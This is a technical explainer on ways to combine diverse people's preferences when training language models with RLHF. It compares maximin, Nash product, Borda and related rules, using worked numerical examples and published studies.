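If every response lost the same 0.65, the ranking would stay the same, but some responses have rewards that are harder to predict. Suppose all 1,000 people value an unusual response at 0.6, with prediction errors of 0.2, and a bland one at 0.4, with errors of 0.1. The lowest predictions will be around $-0.05$ and $0.08$, so maximin chooses the bland response, which everyone likes less. A policy trained this way would tend to favour familiar answers whose rewards are easy to predict.

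The minimum can also be too high when the reward model can't distinguish between people with the same recorded features, so that its predictions don't reflect that one of them hates a response.

A related problem is that small groups' reward models have little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that wanted them mainly positive but also short. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the average minority score was 0.673 when the minority supplied 20% of the feedback and 0.590 when it supplied 1%. The same maximin objective with the true rewards scored 0.808, so estimation error lowered the minority's score considerably even at 20%. The researchers didn't train a policy on the average of the same estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether poor estimates affect maximin more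 than the utilitarian rule.

They address this by learning one set of features from all groups' feedback, as Zhong and colleagues do. This raised the minority's score to 0.725 when its share was 20% and to 0.687 when its share was 1%.

On school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, sharing features raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288 when the minority's share was 5%, but lowered it from 0.296 to 0.270 when its share was 20%. A group with enough data of its own may lose more from having to use shared features than it gains from other people's feedback.

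### One person who dislikes everything

Even with perfect predictions, one person can decide the outcome. Suppose an eleventh person joins the ten in the table and values A at 0.03, B at 0.02, C at 0.01 and D at 0.04. This person has the lowest reward for every response, so maximin ranks the responses as they do and chooses D, even though they barely care which response wins. The earlier choice of C protected the three people outside the original majority, who like D least. The result is the same whether the newcomer's dislike is sincere or exaggerated.

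Leximin helps only when the lowest rewards are exactly tied. If the eleventh person valued every response at 0, maximin would score all four at 0 and training would have nothing to improve. Leximin would compare the next-lowest rewards and choose C. But if the eleventh person's rewards differed by even 0.01, they would still determine which response leximin chose.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a study of allocation methods that protect individuals' data, describes the egalitarian objective and the Nash product as extremely sensitive to a single person's welfare. If one person's welfare is zero, both objectives are zero, regardless of how well everyone else does. The paper adopts the utilitarian objective partly to avoid this sensitivity, which is also a privacy problem because the result can reveal information about that person.

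Subtracting a baseline from each person's rewards removes this power from someone who dislikes everything equally. With the formula from *MPO*, a starting model that gives the four responses equally often and $\tau = 0.1$, the eleventh person's adjusted rewards all lie within 0.02 of zero. Other people have the lowest adjusted reward for every response, so maximin chooses B, as it would without the eleventh person. B replaces C for the same reason as when the zero point was each person's average reward under the starting model. However, if the eleventh person's rewards are low because they speak a language that the model handles badly, subtracting the baseline hides a real disadvantage.

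### How the choice of groups changes the result

Applying maximin to groups' average rewards limits the influence of any one person, but the result depends on how people are grouped. The table shows the lowest group average for each response under different groupings of the same ten people.

| Groups | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate individuals | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | C |
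| Five of the majority, and everyone else | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.41 | B |
| Two groups of five, each with members of the majority and the minority | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.58 | A |

In the last row, one group contains four members of the majority and one of the two people who like B best, and the other contains everyone else. Developers get roughly this kind of split when they group people by a trait that has little to do with the disagreement. Each group's average is then close to the overall average, so maximin gives nearly the same result as the utilitarian rule.

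Sorting people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids sorting them by irrelevant traits. Developers still have to decide how many groups to use. Using too few merges a small minority into a larger group, and using too many leaves some groups with hardly any data.

The group with the lowest average predicted reward determines the next update, whether it makes up 1% of the population or 60%. Dividing a group whose members disagree can therefore change the policy, even though no one's preferences have changed.

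### Softer versions of the rule

Developers can score each response by averaging a chosen fraction of its rewards, starting from the lowest, without dividing people into groups in advance. With 1,000 people and a fraction of 10%, the score is the average of the 100 lowest rewards, so one person who dislikes everything supplies only one of those 100 numbers.

The fraction sets how far the rule departs from maximin. In the table of ten people, C wins if the score is the average of the one, two or three lowest rewards. B wins with four, five or six, A and B tie with seven, and A wins with eight or more.

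Another option is a softened minimum, which counts everyone but gives more weight to people with low rewards. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a formula from earlier work on combining rewards:

$$W(y) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\alpha r_i(y)}\Big)$$

This approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards $-\infty$ and the average as $\alpha$ approaches 0. With $\alpha = -10$, a small gain for someone with a predicted reward of 0.30 counts 90 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.75. In the table of ten people, B wins with $\alpha = -10$ and C wins with $\alpha = -20$.

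These repairs differ in how well they handle prediction errors. The next table again uses the 1,000 people whose true reward is 0.5 and whose predictions have independent errors of 0.2. Bias is how far the score typically lies from 0.5, and variation is the score's standard deviation across sets of predictions.

| Score | Bias | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the rewards | 0 | 0.006 |
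| Lowest reward | −0.65 | 0.07 |
| Average of the lowest 10% | −0.35 | 0.012 |
| Softened minimum with $\alpha = -10$ | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Lowest average among ten random groups of 100 | −0.03 | 0.012 |

Grouping reduces the bias most, because errors cancel within each group before the rule picks the lowest group. It doesn't remove errors that a whole group shares, such as those from a stereotype. Averaging the lowest 10% of predictions still leaves a large bias, but the bias barely grows as the number of people increases.

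Srewa and colleagues tried a different solution that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to rank the answers to opinion survey questions and treated each country as a group. If one country's past score is 0.1 lower than another's, its weight is about 2.7 times as large. When the countries' rewards are similar, the method switches to a plain average.

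One comparison measured how often models trained to match each country's ranking of the answers reproduced it exactly. The worst-served country scored 0.28 under the minimum and 0.31 under the adaptive weights. The gap is small, but it suggests that training on the minimum isn't always the best way to raise the worst-served country's score, possibly because the minimum uses only one country's reward for each question, while the adaptive weights use all of them.

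## The product of predicted rewards: the Nash rule

The average gives everyone's gains the same weight, and the minimum gives all the weight to one person. The Nash rule is in between: everyone counts, but people with low predicted rewards count more. As long as every reward is positive, the rule has three forms that rank responses identically:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y), \qquad \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y)\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log r_i(y).$$

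They train different policies under the same KL penalty, but any of them can be used to work out whose gains matter most. The sum of logarithms is the easiest, because each person contributes a separate term:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_i}\sum_{j} \log r_j = \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A small gain for someone with a predicted reward of 0.1 adds ten times its size to the score, while the same gain for someone at 0.9 adds about 1.1 times its size. The person at 0.1 therefore counts nine times as much per unit of gain. This ratio falls as their reward rises, and at 0.3 they count three times as much as the person at 0.9.

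For larger changes, the effect on the product depends on the ratio of the new reward to the old one, so doubling one person's reward exactly offsets halving another's. In the table of ten people, moving from A to B cuts the rewards of seven people by a sixth, which multiplies the product by about 0.28. The gains of the next two people multiply it by 2.78, and the last person's gain triples it. Together these changes multiply the product by 2.3, so B wins. The size of the majority can still change the result. With twelve people in the majority instead of seven, A would win, whereas under maximin B would win however large the majority was.

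### Nash's solution to the bargaining problem

The product comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which analyzes what two rational people should agree on when both can gain from a deal. In one of its examples, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

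The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but the Nash rule gives it to Jack because he gains so little from the rest of the deal. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, which have a larger total but a product of only 56. Tripling all of Jack's values would give the deal in which Jack gets the ball the larger total, 27 to 26, but that deal has the larger product with or without the tripling.

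*Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes, lists four conditions that together single out Nash's solution:

- Efficiency: no available outcome is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Invariance: rescaling one person's utilities, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the outcome, provided that person's fallback changes in the same way.
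- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the two people didn't choose doesn't change their choice. (Arrow's condition of the same name is different. It concerns how a group ranks two options.)

To prove this, we measure each person's utility from their fallback and choose units so that the point with the highest product is $(1,1)$. No available point can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with $(1,1)$ would give a product above 1. The available points therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require $(1,1)$. Restricting the square to the available points removes only options that weren't chosen, so $(1,1)$ is still the solution.

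The argument relies on Nash's assumption that the bargainers can agree to a lottery between any two outcomes. A policy can randomize between responses in this way but a single response can't, so the theorem supports applying the rule to policies more than to individual responses.

Nash's bargaining solution picks one outcome instead of ranking them all, and it describes a negotiation that never takes place in RLHF. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) applied the idea to collective choice. Its function needs an "origin", a reference option that is one of the worst states for everyone. Nash's reference point was the outcome without a deal, which could be quite comfortable for one side.

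### What to subtract first

With a fallback reward $d_i$ for each person, the rule scores a response by

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i(y) - d_i\big), \qquad \text{where } r_i(y) > d_i \text{ for everyone}.$$

Subtracting the fallback cancels any unknown constant in a person's rewards, and multiplying removes the effect of the unit those rewards are measured in. The rule therefore doesn't require comparing rewards between people, which is its main advantage when rewards come from choices. But developers have to choose the fallback, and different fallbacks can give different winners. The table shows the geometric mean of the ten people's gains.

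| Fallback | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | 0.580 | 0.631 | 0.484 | 0.438 | B |
| Each person's lowest reward among the four | 0.283 | 0.275 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Each person's average under a starting model that gives all four equally often | Vetoed | Vetoed | Vetoed | Vetoed | None |

An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues used the second kind of fallback, each party's lowest reward on the prompt. In the example, C then scores zero because it is the seven people's least favourite response, even though they value it at 0.5. The fallback also depends on which responses count as available. If developers add the gibberish response from the earlier example, everyone's fallback becomes 0 and B wins again.

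The starting model is closer to Nash's idea of a fallback, because it is what people would have without training. With this fallback, the rule excludes any option that would leave someone worse off than they started, so each person has a veto. In the table, the starting model gives the seven an average of 0.765. B would give them 0.75, so any one of them can block it over a loss of 0.015. The other three can block A and D, and the seven can also block C.

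Some mixtures of A and B are acceptable to everyone. The mixture with the highest product gives A about 34% of the time and B the rest. The seven people then gain about 0.035 each, the next two 0.095 each and the last person 0.008. The veto therefore leads to a compromise in this example when the rule is applied to policies, although it rules out every individual response.

With many people, there may be no acceptable mixture either. If one person already gets their favourite response every time, they can't gain, so no policy gives a positive product. Nash avoided this by considering only cases in which both people could gain. A veto also protects whatever the starting model does, including things that should change. For example, someone who enjoys the model's insults could prevent developers from training them away. Using the average rewards of large groups would make vetoes rarer, but each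 group could still veto a change.

### Zero and negative rewards

If one person's predicted reward is zero, the product is zero, however high the other rewards are. Without a fallback, two responses that each leave someone at zero therefore tie, even if one leaves one person there and the other leaves nine. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020), which is about dividing indivisible goods, follows a convention of first maximising the number of people above zero, then the product of those people's values. This convention breaks ties, but it ranks giving ten people 0.01 each above giving nine people 0.9 each and one person nothing.

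Negative rewards cause worse problems because two of them multiply to a positive number. Rewards of −0.5, −0.5 and 1 have a product of 0.25, which is higher than the 0.2 produced by rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 1. The logarithm of a negative reward is also undefined.

These cases would be common. Reward models trained on comparisons can output any number, and prediction errors can push a positive reward below zero. In the earlier example, where 1,000 people all value a response at 0.5 and the predictions have errors of 0.2, about six predictions would be negative.

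One fix is a floor, which replaces every reward below some small number with that number. The choice of floor can change the winner. Suppose the table includes an eleventh person who values B at 0 and the other responses at 0.1. B wins with a floor of 0.05, but A wins with a floor of 0.01. A floor also reverses the rule's priorities for people below it. Raising someone's reward from −0.5 to −0.3 doesn't change the score, so the people who are doing worst get no weight until they pass the floor.

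Adding an offset $c$ to everyone's rewards avoids that, but it changes the weights from $1/r_i$ to $1/(r_i + c)$. With an offset of 0.01, someone at 0 counts 91 times as much as someone at 0.9, so the rule behaves almost like maximin for that person. With an offset of 1, they count only 1.9 times as much, and the rule is close to the average. An offset of about 0.37 is enough to make A beat B in the table.

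Zhong and colleagues use an offset instead of a fallback. Their constant $C_0$ must be larger than $K$, the maximum magnitude of the learned part of any reward. If $C_0$ is $1.1K$, someone whose reward is at the bottom of the possible range counts 21 times as much as someone at the top. This ratio falls to 3 at $2K$ and 1.2 at $10K$. A developer who chooses a large constant to be safe therefore gets a rule close to the utilitarian one.

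### One family from the average to the minimum

The average, the product and the minimum belong to the family economists call isoelastic. For positive rewards, its members are the power means from the discussion of leximin, with an exponent $\alpha$ that runs from 1 (the average) through 0 (the product) down to −∞ (the minimum).

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives the family from conditions on how a rule should rank lists of rewards. The ranking should vary continuously, treat people alike and place a list higher when someone gains and nobody loses. The comparison between two lists should also not depend on the rewards of anyone who gets the same reward in both. Any such rule ranks lists by the sum of some increasing function $g(r_i)$ of each person's reward. If multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number must not change the ranking, $g$ has to be a power or a logarithm.

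The last condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, is that narrowing the gap between two people's rewards without changing their total must not lower the score. This rules out powers above 1, such as adding up squared rewards, which would favour giving everything to one person. The average only just satisfies the principle, since such transfers leave it unchanged. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but the geometric mean is 2 for the first and about 1.73 for the second.

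In this family, a person's weight is proportional to $r_i^{\alpha-1}$, so $\alpha$ determines how much priority the badly off get.

| Rule | Exponent $\alpha$ | Inequality aversion $1-\alpha$ | Weight at 0.1 relative to weight at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between average and product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Product | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2 | 81 |
| Minimum | −∞ | ∞ | No limit |

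Papers on language models use $\alpha$ for both of the middle columns. Zhong and colleagues use it for the exponent, whereas *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* uses it for inequality aversion. In the first paper, $\alpha = 1$ gives the average and $\alpha = 0$ gives the product, and the second paper reverses these values. Copying a setting from one paper to the other without converting it will give the wrong rule, probably without causing an error message.

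The best reason to use the product is that it is the only member of the family whose ranking never changes when one person's rewards are multiplied by a positive number. This helps when some people's rewards have larger units just because they answer more consistently, but only if everyone's zero point is right. Moulin calls the product a sensible compromise between the average and the egalitarian rule, but that doesn't justify an exponent of 0 in particular, because 0 isn't halfway between their exponents, 1 and −∞, in any useful sense.

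The exact exponent often matters little. In the table of ten people, B wins for every exponent between about −4.2 and 0.45, A wins above that range, and C wins below it. The study of consensus statements drew its inequality aversion at random during training so that the system would work with many rules. Its human test found no reliable differences between the average, the product and the minimum.

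### Judging a policy by its worst plausible product

The weight $1/r_i$ is very large when $r_i$ is near zero, so errors in low predicted rewards can badly distort the result. Pessimistic Nash Welfare, an algorithm from Zhong and colleagues, accounts for uncertainty before multiplying the rewards. It works at the policy level and has four steps.

1. Estimate each party's reward weights $\theta_m$ from its comparisons, using the directions that all parties share.
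2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are still plausible given the data. The set is narrow in directions that the party's comparisons cover well and wide in the others.
3. Score each policy by the lowest geometric mean that any combination of plausible weights would give:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M \text{ plausible}}\; \prod_{m=1}^{M} V_m(\pi;\theta_m)^{1/M},$$

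where $V_m(\pi;\theta_m)$ is party $m$'s average reward under the policy if its weights are $\theta_m$.

4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

All the values are positive and each party has its own confidence set, so the worst product is the product of each party's worst plausible value. Suppose two parties' estimated values are both 0.6 under one policy, but the first could be as low as 0.55 and the second as low as 0.25. The score is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25} \approx 0.37$. Another policy, with both values estimated at 0.5 and neither plausibly below 0.45, scores 0.45 and wins.

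This guards against policies that look good only because there is little data about them. It can also give a party extra weight because developers know less about it, rather than because it is worse off. Under the first policy, the two parties have the same estimated value, but a gain in the second party's worst plausible value counts 2.2 times as much as an equal gain in the first party's.

The guarantee says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, the chosen policy's true geometric mean falls short of the best achievable one by no more than

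$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $M$ the number of parties, $d$ the number of features and $r$ the number of shared directions. $C^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the kinds of response the best policy gives. If no party compared responses like those, $C^*$ is huge and the guarantee is useless. Zhong and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than a multiple of $\sqrt{r/n}$ in the worst case. When there are many parties, the main term of their bound is about $\sqrt{r}$ times this limit.

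Like the earlier bound on each party's estimated reward, the guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry choices, linear rewards and parties that differ enough to reveal every shared direction. The comparisons must also vary in every feature, which is a demanding assumption. If all the responses to a prompt share a feature, such as its topic, comparing them reveals nothing about how much a party values that feature. The method requires this information because it multiplies levels of reward, not just differences. The benchmark is the best deterministic policy for the chosen $C_0$, so the guarantee doesn't help with choosing $C_0$ or cover policies that mix responses.

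A second guarantee, on efficiency, limits how much any other deterministic policy could improve one party's value without making another party worse off. The limit grows in proportion to the number of parties, so it is much more informative for ten organisations than for ten thousand individuals.

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm in their simulation with 24 parties. It had only three prompts with nine possible responses each, so they could consider all 729 deterministic policies. The algorithm came closer to the best geometric mean than pooled reward models or separate estimates of each party's rewards did. None of these baselines was pessimistic, so the simulation doesn't show how much pessimism contributed. Developers can't list every policy for a real language model, so Zhong and colleagues suggest alternating between improving the policy and finding the worst plausible weights,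 but they haven't tried this at scale.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback has a similar name to the Nash rule but is a different method. It uses Nash's idea of an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes it as a symmetric game between two policies whose payoffs always add up to the same total. Each policy answers the prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

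The method is meant to handle majority preferences that form a cycle, which no single reward can represent. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without a KL penalty, it mixes several responses when there is a cycle, but always gives the same response if that response beats every other one by majority vote. The method doesn't multiply anything, and it doesn't need individual rewards or a record of who made each comparison.

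If people always choose the response they like more, D beats each of the other responses in the table of ten people by seven votes to three. Nash learning would therefore train the model to always answer D, which has the lowest product of the four.

The two methods also differ in the earlier example, where two halves of the population have opposite preferences and the Nash rule selects the compromise. Every response wins half its comparisons there, so every policy is an equilibrium and Nash learning does not favor the compromise.

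## Ranks instead of amounts: the Borda rule

The Borda rule uses only the order in which each person ranks the responses, so unlike the Nash rule, it doesn't need a meaningful zero for each person.

Developers who have individual reward models can apply the rule in four steps.

1. Sample $m$ candidate responses to a prompt.
2. Predict each person's reward for every candidate, and sort the candidates into a ranking for each person.
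3. Award points by rank, from $m-1$ for each person's favourite down to 0 for the last.
4. Average the points over people and divide by $m-1$, so that the training signal lies between 0 and 1.

In the table of ten people, D gets 21 of a possible 30 points, so its signal is 0.70. A gets 0.57, B gets 0.50 and C gets 0.23. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers that response to a randomly chosen other response.

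Each of the ten people controls a tenth of the points, so one extremely low prediction can't decide the outcome, as it can under maximin or the Nash rule. But A loses seven points to D among the majority and gains back only three from the other three people, whose predictions favour A by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05.

### Why pooled reward models follow Borda's order

Most developers never carry out these steps, but in an idealised case a pooled reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule. This requires unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to set each response's score independently of the others.

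Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the share of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ that $y$ wins. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the rewards $r$ that maximise

$$\sum_{y \neq y'} p(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

At the maximum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. This gives

$$\sum_{y'\neq y} p(y \succ y') \;=\; \sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

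The left side is the average number of Borda points that $y$ gets from each person; call it $B(y)$. The right side is the number of points the fitted model predicts. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $y$ tied with itself, turns the right side into one function that is the same for every response:

$$B(y)+\tfrac12 = f\big(r(y)\big), \qquad f(t)=\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(t-r(y')\big).$$

Each term of $f$ increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

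If the ten people always choose the response they like more, the fitted rewards are about 0.67 for D, 0.23 for A, 0.01 for B and −0.91 for C. From these, the model predicts that D beats A 61% of the time, B 66% and C 83%. D actually beats each of them 70% of the time. The individual predictions are wrong, but both sets of win rates add up to 2.1 points because the fit guarantees only that the totals match.

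Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford. Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the choices came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF. Their version includes a penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite when one response always wins. The penalty adds another increasing term to $f$, so the order stays the same. Two later papers give their own proofs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) starts from people's full rankings, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) leaves out the penalty.

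*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) warns that the result may fail without equal numbers of comparisons. Suppose almost every comparison in the example involved C. Nine people prefer B to C and only seven prefer D to C, so the fit would put B first, about 2.2 points above C, with D only 0.85 above C. When developers draw both responses independently from a language model, the pooled fit follows a version of the Borda score that gives more weight to comparisons against responses the model gives often.

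### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

If developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting, every $p(y \succ y')$ becomes 1 or 0. The left side of the equation is then the number of responses that $y$ beats by majority, and ranking responses by that number is the Copeland rule.

Unlike Borda, Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority. Suppose six of ten people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other four rank them Y, Z, X. Copeland ranks X first because X beats both Y and Z by six votes to four. Borda ranks Y first, with 14 points to X's 12, because it gives more weight to the unanimous preference for Y over Z than to X's narrow majorities.

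For the ten people in the table, the two rules give the same ranking. Other voting rules also use pairwise majorities. One is the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose statements for a group.

### How much strength of preference survives

If the three people outside the majority lowered their rewards for D to −100, D would still get 21 points, because all three already rank it last. With only two candidates, the Borda rule is a majority vote, which is why it goes against the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

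As Siththaranjan and colleagues describe it, the utilitarian rule averages people's rewards for a response, whereas Borda averages the percentile at which each person places it among the candidates. If someone's rewards for many candidates follow a bell curve, moving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84. Moving it from two standard deviations above the mean to three raises its percentile only from 97.7 to 99.9. Both moves add the same amount of reward, but Borda gives the first about 16 times as much weight.

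Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also proved that the two rules rank responses in the same order when people's deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. In the Pell Grant example, the distribution is not the same for each response, because a few students deviate from the average much more than the rest, and only on responses about the grant.

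Pooled reward models can retain some information about strength, because people don't always choose the response they like more. Suppose someone who values two responses at $u$ and $u'$, on a scale from 0 to 1, picks the first with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-u')\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharp people's choices are. With a small $\beta$, the logistic curve is almost straight over the whole range of gaps, so the pooled fit ranks responses by their average reward. With a very large $\beta$, people always choose the one they like more, and the fit follows their strict rankings.

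In the table of ten people, A has the highest average and stays first in the pooled fit until $\beta$ reaches about 91. At that value, the seven people pick D over A 71% of the time, even though they score D only 0.01 higher. Real choices between such similar responses are probably much noisier.

Explicit Borda removes this information by treating a predicted gap of 0.01 as a definite preference. Errors in the predictions can partly restore it. If each predicted reward has an independent error of 0.2, the predictions rank D above A only 51% of the time for each of the seven. A would then average 18.3 points and D 16.6. Less accurate predictions would bring the result closer to the utilitarian one.

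### When Borda finds a compromise

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that are consistently acceptable over ones with stronger support from fewer people. This description and the one in the Pell Grant example can both be right, although they seem to conflict.

When six people rank X, Y, Z and four rank Y, Z, X, the compromise Y wins. Nobody ranks Y last, and it beats X even though most people rank X first. With seven people in the first group and three in the second, X would win by 14 points to 13. Borda therefore finds a compromise only if one is among the candidates and the majority isn't too large.

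The Borda rule also measures acceptability by rank alone. Suppose the six value X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the four value Y, Z and X at 1, 0.5 and 0. Y has the highest average, 0.70 against 0.60 for X, so choosing it makes sense on utilitarian grounds too. Now suppose the four instead value Y, Z and X at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so that they only mildly object to X. X then averages 0.72 against 0.50 for Y, but Borda still chooses Y because the rankings are the same. X also wins a majority vote against each of the other two, so Borda can reject the response with the highest average even when majorities favor it.

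Critics often say the Borda rule favors bland answers, because an answer that everyone ranks in the middle can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate. That could be a good result for a question about abortion but a bad one for a request for a poem.

### Near-copies of a response

Adding candidates can change the Borda winner, even if they are almost identical to an existing response. Suppose developers add copies of B to the ten-person example, and everyone ranks each copy just below the previous one.

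| Copies of B added | D | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 | 15 | 7 | D |
| One | 28 | 24 | 25 | 8 | D |
| Two | 35 | 31 | 35 | 9 | B and D tie |
| Three | 42 | 38 | 45 | 10 | B |

Each copy of B adds seven points to D's score, because seven people prefer D to B, and ten points to B's score, because all ten prefer B to the copy. This holds however small the differences between B and its copies are.

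If everyone were instead indifferent between B and its copies, each copy would give B only five points, because a tie counts as half a point, and D would keep its lead. But exact copies of another response can still change the winner. With four exact copies of C, B beats D by 51 points to 49, because nine people prefer B to C and only seven prefer D to C.

This is a practical problem for language models. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings depends on how the model samples and how developers filter its output, as well as on what people want. Developers can delete exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to identify.

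Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that ordinary pooled fitting has the same weakness and proposed a repair. They represent each response as a point in space and give it a weight $w(y)$, the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. The fitted rewards rank responses by the weighted win rate

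$$\sum_{y'} w(y')\,p(y \succ y').$$

In their illustration, the space is a unit square, and the candidates at the corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last candidate at $(0.9,1)$ leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy about 0.395. Together they have only slightly more weight than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

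Suppose each of the four responses in the ten-person example represents a quarter of the space, B shares its quarter equally with its three copies, and a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie. D's weighted win rate stays at 65%, while B's rises from 50% to 59%. Even with unlimited copies, B would reach only 62.5%. B's rate rises only because everyone always prefers the original to its copies. Under the theorem's assumptions, people's rewards change smoothly and their choices are noisy, so near-identical responses would win almost equally often and the copies would have almost no effect.

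Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three kinds of raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the ordinary reward model scored answers about romance highest on average, but after they added near-copies, it scored answers about art highest. The weighted model's average scores for the three topics hardly changed.

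That example uses one prompt with simulated raters, and the researchers doubt that ordinary answers about Paris divide so neatly. The method also replaces one difficulty with another, because developers have to decide how to measure the distance between responses. If their measure puts a polite refusal close to a rude one, the two will share a weight even if people feel very differently about them.

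### How much average reward Borda can lose

A method that learns from choices may not pick the response with the highest average reward. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward it achieves. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves a fifth of the best achievable average reward.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how distortion grows with $\beta$, the sharpness of people's choices, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their results depend on the quantity

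$$\kappa = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. If each person makes one comparison and there are many candidates, no method can guarantee a distortion below $\kappa$, even with unlimited people. Without a KL constraint, Borda's distortion is at most $\kappa^2$, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, or twice the best possible. It therefore grows at least linearly and at most quadratically. With $\beta = 10$, $\kappa$ is about 5 and the upper bound for Borda is about 25.

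An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let $\beta = 10$, and suppose one person in 21 values a special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 20 people value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The special response then has five times the average reward of any other. Yet it wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the one person picks it nearly every time and the other 20 pick it 47.5% of the time. The other responses also win half of theirs, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special one.

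A person who cares a hundred times as much can't choose a hundred times as decisively, because nobody can pick a response more than 100% of the time. The logistic curve therefore flattens as the gap between two responses grows, and $\kappa$ measures this flattening as the ratio of the curve's slope at zero to its average slope up to the largest possible gap. The proof for Borda compares the winner with the best response through their results against other candidates, so the ratio enters twice. Nash learning from human feedback plays its policy directly against every alternative, including the best one, so the ratio enters only once and the method's distortion is exactly $\kappa$.

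When explicit Borda is applied to people's true rankings, there is no limit to how many times higher a rejected option's average reward can be than the winner's. If 51 of 100 people value X at 0.01 and Y at 0, and the other 49 value X at 0 and Y at 1, the rule picks X although Y's average reward is 96 times as high. Reducing the 0.01 further makes the ratio as large as we like. If developers trust the sizes of the predicted rewards, turning them into ranks discards the information needed to avoid this. Explicit Borda makes more sense when they trust only the order.

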